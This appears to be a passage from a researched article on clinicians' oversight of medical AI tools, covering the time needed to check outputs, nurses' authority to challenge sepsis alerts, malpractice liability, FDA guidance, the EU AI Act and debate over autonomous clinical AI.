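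All of these comparisons used written cases or selected images, with the relevant facts already gathered. Bentegeac and colleagues say their result does not justify replacing doctors, partly because real records are fragmented and noisy. They cite a review of 4,609 clinical studies of LLMs, in which the models outperformed people in only 33% of direct comparisons. They did so less often when the tasks were more realistic and the clinicians more experienced.

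Doctors probably add the most when they have information that the model lacks. A doctor who has examined the patient, or who knows that a laboratory sample was spoiled, has a good reason to override even a very accurate tool. The reason is weaker if the doctor has only the written case that the model was given and prefers another diagnosis. It is unclear whether doctors can learn to tell these situations apart, because few experiments give them information that the model lacks.

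More accurate models also give doctors less practice at catching errors. Suppose a doctor reviews 2,000 outputs a year from a tool that is wrong 1% of the time. She sees 20 wrong outputs. If she catches them at the same rate as the very experienced radiologists, she catches nine and may never learn about most of the other 11.

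## Time, authority and legal responsibility during care

In most experiments on wrong AI outputs, doctors review one case at a time with no other patients waiting, which is easier than working in a real clinic. In a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argue that a clinician's judgement protects patients only if she knows the system, has time to assess its outputs, has the authority to challenge them, and can intervene in practice. According to Duke Health's *Comment*, the three writers want hospitals to build these conditions into how they buy, run and retire a tool, instead of relying on "individual vigilance".

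### Knowledge of the system

Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, distinguishes the information a hospital needs before it adopts a tool from the information that should come with each output. A doctor in clinic mostly sees the second type. A sepsis alert might show her that a patient scored high because of a fast heart rate and a high white cell count, but not that about seven in eight such alerts are false, as they were at Michigan.

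Sometimes a doctor cannot judge whether her patient resembles the population an AI system was trained on, because nobody has described that population. Fewer than 5% of the AI systems the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020 disclosed the racial make-up of their data, according to W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, cited in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*.

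When clinicians know what a tool measures, they can find serious faults without any programming. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes the BioButton, a chest sensor that UC Davis Health introduced on a bone marrow transplant unit in 2023. It tracked vital signs such as heart rate, temperature and breathing, and nurses heard that it could help detect bleeding in the brain early. Melissa Beebe, a nurse on the unit, objected that those vital signs change late in this kind of stroke. The earlier signs are slurred speech, poor balance and difficulty waking the patient, none of which the device measured.

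Beebe needed only the list of inputs and her clinical experience. She was also a union representative and had asked for a formal discussion before the rollout, but she says managers had few clear answers about how fast nurses should respond or how the device would work on different body types. The hospital dropped the device after about a year because its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

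Clinicians therefore need to know fairly little about each tool. Its purpose, its inputs and a few figures from the hospital's own audit could fit on one page.

### Time to assess the output

Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day, uses 2.3 AI tools for each, and spends one minute checking each output. The checking takes

20 × 2.3 × 1 minute = 46 minutes a day.

These inputs are assumptions. The figure of 2.3 is the average number of AI uses per doctor in the American Medical Association survey, and some of those uses, such as summarising research, don't arise with every patient. The result also depends heavily on how long each check takes.

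| Time per output | Time per day for 46 outputs | Equivalent in 20-minute appointments |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 11.5 minutes | 0.6 |
| 1 minute | 46 minutes | 2.3 |
| 3 minutes | 2 hours 18 minutes | 6.9 |
| 5 minutes | 3 hours 50 minutes | 11.5 |

A clinician can read a risk score and move on in fifteen seconds, whereas deciding from a patient's record whether she had a condition takes five minutes under the earlier assumption.

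Checking for 46 minutes a day takes 169 hours over 220 working days, worth about $22,400 at doctors' median pay. A one-time 20-hour course takes time worth $2,653. A hospital that pays for the course but doesn't lengthen appointments has covered only the smaller cost. Its doctors must then spend less time with patients, work in the evenings or check less.

#### Reviewing an AI's consultations

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a Google study, shows how long a thorough review might take. It used a version of AMIE, Google's conversational medical system, that questions patients by text but must not give them individual medical advice. After the conversation, AMIE writes a clinical note and drafts a message to the patient with a diagnosis and plan. A primary care doctor sees the transcript, note and draft on one screen.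 The doctor can edit the note and draft, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. In each scenario, the AI, early-career doctors, and nurse practitioners or physician assistants did separate consultations under the same restrictions. The overseeing doctors had a median of 12 years' experience and did not know whether a person or the AI had done the consultation.

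Doctors took about 60% as long to review the AI's work as doctors in an earlier study took to complete a full text consultation. At that rate, if a full consultation takes 15 minutes, a review takes nine, and 20 reviews take three hours. Reviewing saves time, though the comparison is between two separate studies. It still takes much longer than a minute, because the doctor has to understand the case before she can disagree with the AI. Reviews of the AI's notes took slightly longer than reviews of the clinicians' notes, probably because the AI wrote more.

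The extra time did little to improve the diagnoses. The overseeing doctors accepted the AI's message, sometimes after editing it, in 93.3% of scenarios. Independent doctors compared the diagnoses before and after editing and found that the edits improved the AI's diagnoses in 6.7% of scenarios (four cases) and made them worse in 21.7% (13 cases). Edits to the early-career doctors' notes improved the diagnosis in 20%. The AI's leading diagnosis was usually right, so there was less to correct, but the independent doctors approved of the overseeing doctor's final decision in only half of the AI's scenarios. In most cases they thought the overseeing doctor had not edited the note appropriately.

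Some of the doctors' edits helped in other ways, by shortening the AI's notes, removing invented details or adding advice to escalate care. To learn about workload, the researchers interviewed seven of the overseeing doctors and gave them a version of a NASA questionnaire on effort. Because these seven doctors each reviewed only a few cases, their answers can't show how carefully a doctor would read the last of 20 cases on a busy afternoon.

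Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study does not replicate existing practice and probably underestimates the clinicians, who were not used to taking a history without giving advice. The system also ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model. A newer one might write shorter notes with fewer mistakes, which would speed up the review but leave the doctor even less to improve.

#### Checking AI-written notes

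Many more doctors review notes that an AI tool has written after listening to a visit. Good measurements of how long this checking takes seem to be lacking. Studies have found that the tools save anywhere from a negligible amount of time to 22 minutes a day, according to Scientific American. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, asks what return a hospital gets from "saving six minutes per day".

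*The doctor's blind spot*, a blog post and a weak source, describes a pilot at UC Davis in which about 95% of AI-written notes were free from significant errors. To illustrate, at that rate a doctor who signed 20 notes a day without checking them would sign about one with a significant error. Nothing marks the bad note, so she would have to read all 20 to find it. At a minute each, that would take 20 minutes, more than three times the saving Shah mentions.

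The reported time savings may already account for the time doctors spent correcting notes. If so, doctors who skim the notes save the most time, and a large saving may reflect less careful checking.

### Authority to challenge the output

Adam Hart, an emergency nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Nevada, had the knowledge and time to question an alert but not the authority. Scientific American reports that an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure and the hospital's system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart examined the woman and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, so a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs.

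Hart explained this, but the charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert. He refused. A doctor overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. IBJ's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* gives a similar account, in which the treatment changed only after the doctor stepped in. Both articles rely largely on Hart, and the hospital would not comment on the case.

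The alert may have been correct. Neither article establishes whether the woman had sepsis, and Hart objected to the treatment that the protocol attached to the flag. An audit could count the alert as a success even though following the protocol might have killed her. Hart needed only to look at the patient, without knowing anything about the algorithm, and to have somebody listen to him, which depended on a doctor being within earshot.

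Hospital rules can make this problem routine. Beebe once received a sepsis alert for a patient with leukaemia and was sure that the algorithm had not taken the leukaemia into account. She needed a doctor's approval to override it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*. At a Kaiser Permanente hospital, intensive care nurse Elven Mitchell estimates that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Policy still requires bedside staff to evaluate each one, which takes them away from patients they already know to be at high risk. (Kaiser says its care teams make the decisions and that it tests and monitors its tools rigorously.)

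One reason for such rules is that early treatment of sepsis saves lives, and a hospital that let any tired nurse dismiss an alert would miss some cases. But the hospital could let nurses pause the treatment, record a reason and get a doctor's decision within minutes. Hart could then have objected as part of the protocol instead of defying it.

Doctors have more formal authority, but they can be blamed for using it. In Toro-Tobon's example, an endocrinologist thinks a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst. If she overrides the AI's warning and the nodule turns out to be cancer, she takes the blame.

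Suppose she is right about 98 of 100 such nodules. If she overrides every warning, she spares 98 patients a biopsy and delays two cancer diagnoses. If she accepts every warning, those 98 have an unnecessary biopsy, and most will be relieved by the result. The two delayed diagnoses are much more likely to lead to complaints, so accepting may be safer for her even when she thinks overriding is better for the patient. Training in automation bias would not change this incentive.

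### How accepting and overriding create liability

Under American law, a doctor's legal risk depends less on whether she agrees with the AI than on whether she gives standard care, according to a 2019 *JAMA* analysis by Price and colleagues, which HealthExec summarises.

| The AI recommends | If the doctor accepts | If the doctor overrides and gives the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Little risk of liability | Higher risk if the patient comes to harm |
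| Non-standard care | Higher risk if the patient comes to harm | Little risk of liability |

The table makes the endocrinologist look safer than Toro-Tobon suggests. If guidelines advise against a biopsy for a simple cyst, she has given standard care. But in court, the two sides would dispute whether she was right to call it a cyst, and the patient's lawyer could use the AI's warning, which would be in the record. Her best protection is probably a note, written at the time, of what she saw on the ultrasound.

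English law reaches similar results through a different test. Berz explains that a doctor is not negligent just because she was wrong. Since *Bolam* (1957), courts have asked whether a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what she did. The court in *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must have a logical basis. An endocrinologist therefore has a good defence if competent colleagues would also have called the nodule a cyst, for sound reasons.

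A harder case is an AI that is more accurate than doctors on average. Some American scholars have predicted that malpractice law will eventually require doctors in certain fields to use such a system. Berz disagrees, arguing that doctors have a duty to use or follow an AI tool only if their institution has endorsed it and they have enough information to judge whether it suits the patient. An AI that is more accurate on average can still perform poorly for a minority group, so a doctor treating a patient from that group may have good reason not to follow it.

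Overriding an AI alert becomes legally riskier for a clinician once the hospital writes the alert into its protocol. English courts expect a doctor who departs from an established protocol to explain why, and overriding the alert then counts as a departure.

According to *Understanding AI's Potential Impact on Clinician Liability* in Physician's Weekly, a doctor who signs an AI-written note is fully liable for its content, just as she would be if a human scribe had written it. A doctor with 20 unread notes at the end of the day therefore takes on a legal risk with each one she signs.

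According to *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine*, hospitals that deploy untested tools or fail to train their staff may share the liability, as may developers whose systems are flawed. But the clinician is the easiest to identify, since her name is on the decision. *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence* warns that clinicians could become a mere "sense check" on the AI while bearing the legal consequences of its advice.

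Records affect who bears the loss, because a patient normally has to prove negligence, and that is difficult if nobody can reconstruct what the AI displayed. Berz argues that courts may draw conclusions against a party that failed to preserve or disclose information within its control. That gives hospitals a reason to log each output, the version of the model and the clinician's response. Auditors could also use the log to measure how often clinicians override the tool.

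These legal analyses apply existing principles to mostly hypothetical cases, so actual verdicts may differ.

### Practical ability to intervene

A clinician with permission to override a tool may still be unable to stop it from acting, depending mainly on whether it acts before or after she sees the output. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* distinguishes human-in-the-loop systems, in which a person decides whether to use each output, from human-on-the-loop systems, in which the AI acts first and staff review some of its actions later.

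The Google system keeps a human in the loop because a doctor must approve each diagnosis before it reaches the patient. Scientific American describes other possibilities, including a system that adjusts a patient's oxygen flow by itself, which would put the human on the loop. The patient might get too little oxygen for several minutes before a nurse noticed a wrong setting. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) compares on-the-loop oversight to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student turns up at the office.

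Reviewing an algorithm's work afterwards is more reasonable when staff can still correct its mistakes. Mount Sinai, a New York health system, uses an AI agent called Sofiya to phone patients with instructions before a heart procedure. The director of the unit says Sofiya saved over 200 nursing hours in five months, while a nurse at the hospital testified that nurses still have to check its work. A nurse who discovers a wrong instruction before the procedure can call the patient to correct it.

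Intervening also takes skill. A doctor who switches off a failed image-reading algorithm has to read the scan herself, and she may be out of practice.

#### The comparison with aviation

Airlines have dealt with this problem for decades. In *Flight rules for clinical AI* (2026), Ong, Merle and colleagues, a group of clinicians and aviation experts, describe how automation made flying safer but weakened pilots' manual skills and awareness. In 2013, the pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 relied on an automatic system to control their speed as they approached San Francisco. They had set it up wrongly and did not notice the aircraft becoming too slow to stay in the air, and it crashed.

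When pilots no longer understand what the automation is doing, their rule is to reduce it step by step or disconnect it and fly manually. Ong and colleagues want doctors to prepare for the same situation with simulated AI failures, regular practice without AI and unannounced "surprise breaks" from it. They also suggest that hospitals monitor how often clinicians agree with the AI. A high rate of agreement is hard to interpret alone, since it could mean that the tool is excellent or that clinicians aren't checking its output.

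The comparison with aviation fails in several places. Aircraft of one model are nearly identical, whereas patients differ biologically and can refuse treatment. Aviation has strong central bodies that enforce its safety rules, while healthcare's equivalents are often fragmented or poorly funded. An automatic landing system also has certified limits, such as a maximum crosswind, and pilots may not use it beyond them. An LLM has no such tested limits, and it may give a wrong answer in the same confident tone as a right one.

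Doctors also don't get training time comparable to that of pilots. The European Union requires pilots to spend 48 hours in a simulator every three years, or 16 hours a year. The same requirement would take 8,000 hours a year at a hospital with 500 doctors, worth about $1.1 million at American median pay. A pilot monitors one flight at a time, while a doctor may get algorithm outputs about 20 patients in a day and also has to treat them all.

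### What the rules require in late 2026

#### The FDA's test of independent review

The FDA's guidance on decision-support software, dated 29 January 2026, replaced a version issued three weeks earlier, and the agency lists it as final. Such software must meet four legal conditions to stay outside the device rules. The condition relevant to oversight is independent review, which is meant to keep the professional from relying primarily on the software's recommendations.

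According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the background information the FDA wants clinicians to have should be in plain language and can come in the software or its labelling. The National Law Review reports that the agency will also consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is.

The test concerns the software's purpose and the information that comes with it, not whether anyone has time to use that information. A product could pass with excellent documentation and still be used in a clinic where doctors have 15 seconds per output and rely on it almost completely.

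A product that fails the test is classed as a device, not banned. The test therefore determines how much outside checking a tool gets, but it doesn't give doctors more time or nurses any authority. The guidance counts registered nurses as health care professionals, so the FDA assumes that they too can review the basis of a recommendation, but a hospital can still require them to follow the alert.

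The agency also does not intend to enforce device rules for software that offers only one recommendation, if just one is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the document, includes the example of software that suggests a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. A doctor who sees a single drug has to think of the alternatives herself.

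#### The EU AI Act

European law comes closer to meeting the four conditions. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system. Article 26(2) requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, concludes that hospitals must designate qualified staff for each high-risk system and give them the authority and technical means to adapt or deactivate it.

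Article 26(2) covers knowledge and authority but does not mention time. A hospital could argue that giving clinicians a phone number for the IT department counts as "support". Interpreting the word to mean protected time for review would be more useful.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

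A separate and earlier requirement covers AI literacy. As passed in 2024, Article 4 of the EU AI Act required organisations that use AI to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff from February 2025, but it did not specify hours of training or require a test. The European Commission's Omnibus proposal would have moved much of this responsibility to governments, so hospitals need to consult the amended text.

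European data protection law gives people special safeguards against important decisions made solely by automated means. These safeguards may not apply when a clinician formally makes the decision, even if she approved the AI's output without really reading it.

#### American state laws

Some American states make a licensed clinician responsible by law. Illinois prohibits AI from delivering psychotherapy or making treatment decisions in that field without a licensed clinician's supervision, according to the Cato Institute's *AI in Clinical Practice*. In California, only licensed professionals may make the medical necessity judgements that deny, delay or change health services. These laws establish who must decide, but requiring supervision doesn't ensure that the supervisor has enough time to do it.

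A pilot project in Utah uses a chatbot to renew prescriptions. Supporters say this gives doctors more time, but physicians' associations object to removing human oversight.

### Whether clinicians should stay in the loop

Toro-Tobon and colleagues think the present arrangement shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. It depends on the assumption that clinicians can reliably detect the errors of complex systems while caring for patients, which the researchers consider fragile. Experiments in which clinicians followed wrong outputs at high rates support their view.

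Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues go further in *Who's really in the loop?*, a June 2026 viewpoint in *The Lancet*. According to a summary by Pakenham-Walsh (2026), they call clinician review symbolic reassurance. They argue that a single reviewer cannot see harms that fall on particular groups of patients, which fits the case of the algorithm that predicted cost. They also argue that review by a constantly available clinician is unrealistic in poorer countries, where each doctor has far more patients. They want to move liability to the organisations that design and deploy the tools, and to give communities the power to suspend harmful systems.

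If liability moved to the hospital, the endocrinologist could override a warning with less personal risk, but she might also be less careful. The hospital would have a stronger reason to audit its tools and allow time for review, because it would pay for the errors. "Symbolic" seems too strong as a general description. Hart's examination of his patient was not symbolic, and experienced clinicians do reject some wrong outputs. The word is fairer when a doctor signs dozens of outputs she has had no time to read.

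Price starts from the same weaknesses but is more concerned with patients who have no specialist. Clinicians in the loop are often ineffective, unavailable or both, according to a University of Michigan Law School interview with him about his 2025 *Emory Law Journal* article, *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*. A tool that does an ophthalmologist's work but needs an ophthalmologist to check every answer is useless in a town without one.

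For now, he wants hospitals to tell clinicians exactly what their role is. Explaining a result kindly to a patient is a different job from verifying its accuracy. In the longer term, he wants regulators to evaluate some tools by how well they perform with minimal oversight in places with little medical expertise. Experts would then check random samples of the outputs.

Checking a random sample takes much less time than reviewing every output. If about 5% of outputs are wrong, a random sample of 300 estimates the error rate to within roughly 2.5 percentage points. At five minutes per output, checking the sample takes 25 hours. If 500 doctors each spent 46 minutes a day on review, they would spend 383 hours every day. Sampling would not help a patient whose wrong output fell outside the sample, so it is safe only if the tool already performs well enough. Establishing that requires a performance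 audit, which many small hospitals cannot do alone. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, has reported a proposal for Congress to create a federal office that would certify autonomous clinical AI and charge developers for certification.

Another option is to send doctors only the doubtful cases. *Beyond Benchmarks* proposes accepting outputs that are very likely to be right, rejecting those that are likely to be wrong, and having a human review only the borderline ones. If a tenth of the 46 daily outputs were borderline, the doctor could spend five minutes on each and finish in 23 minutes, half the time in the original example. But wrong outputs that the system rated very likely to be right would reach the patient without review. AMIA, the medical informatics association, has proposed more human oversight where the potential for harm is greater. That would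 help because a dangerous drug would get a human check even when the system's confidence score was high.

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 article in *JAMA* by Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues, takes the most radical position, arguing that AI alone is likely to outperform both doctors and doctors with AI at five tasks, including diagnosis, ordering tests and managing chronic disease. According to Medical Economics, the article relies partly on a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, to argue that once AI is reliably better than doctors at a task, adding a doctor tends to make the results worse. Khosla Ventures, an investment firm, promotes the *JAMA* article on its website.

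That agrees with the trials in which a model scored higher alone than with a doctor. In those trials, however, the model usually had all the relevant facts in writing. Ziad Obermeyer, who studied the cost-predicting algorithm, told Scientific American that models will never have all the data a clinician has, such as how patients walk or answer questions. A model working only from the record would have missed the reason for Hart's objection if nobody had recorded the catheter or the kidney failure.

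Professional bodies want to keep the doctor in charge. The American College of Physicians holds that AI should "complement and not supplant" clinicians' decisions. Ong and colleagues also want the clinician to remain "pilot-in-command", and cite a large international survey in which patients preferred clinicians to lead diagnosis when AI was involved. Berz wants the clinician to remain the legally accountable decision-maker, but only with institutional support and enough information about the tool.

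Patients have good reason to want a person who can explain a decision and answer for it. But being accountable doesn't make a doctor better at finding errors, and she can explain a treatment plan without having checked every algorithmic score used to make it. A hospital could leave her responsible for the final plan and for discussing it with the patient, and take responsibility itself for the tool's error rate.

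Accurate models alone would not be enough to remove the clinician from care, because insurers have no payment category for care without one, and regulation and liability still assume a supervising human, as epocrates notes in its summary of the *JAMA* article. Emanuel and colleagues nevertheless expect autonomous AI in some clinical work by 2030.
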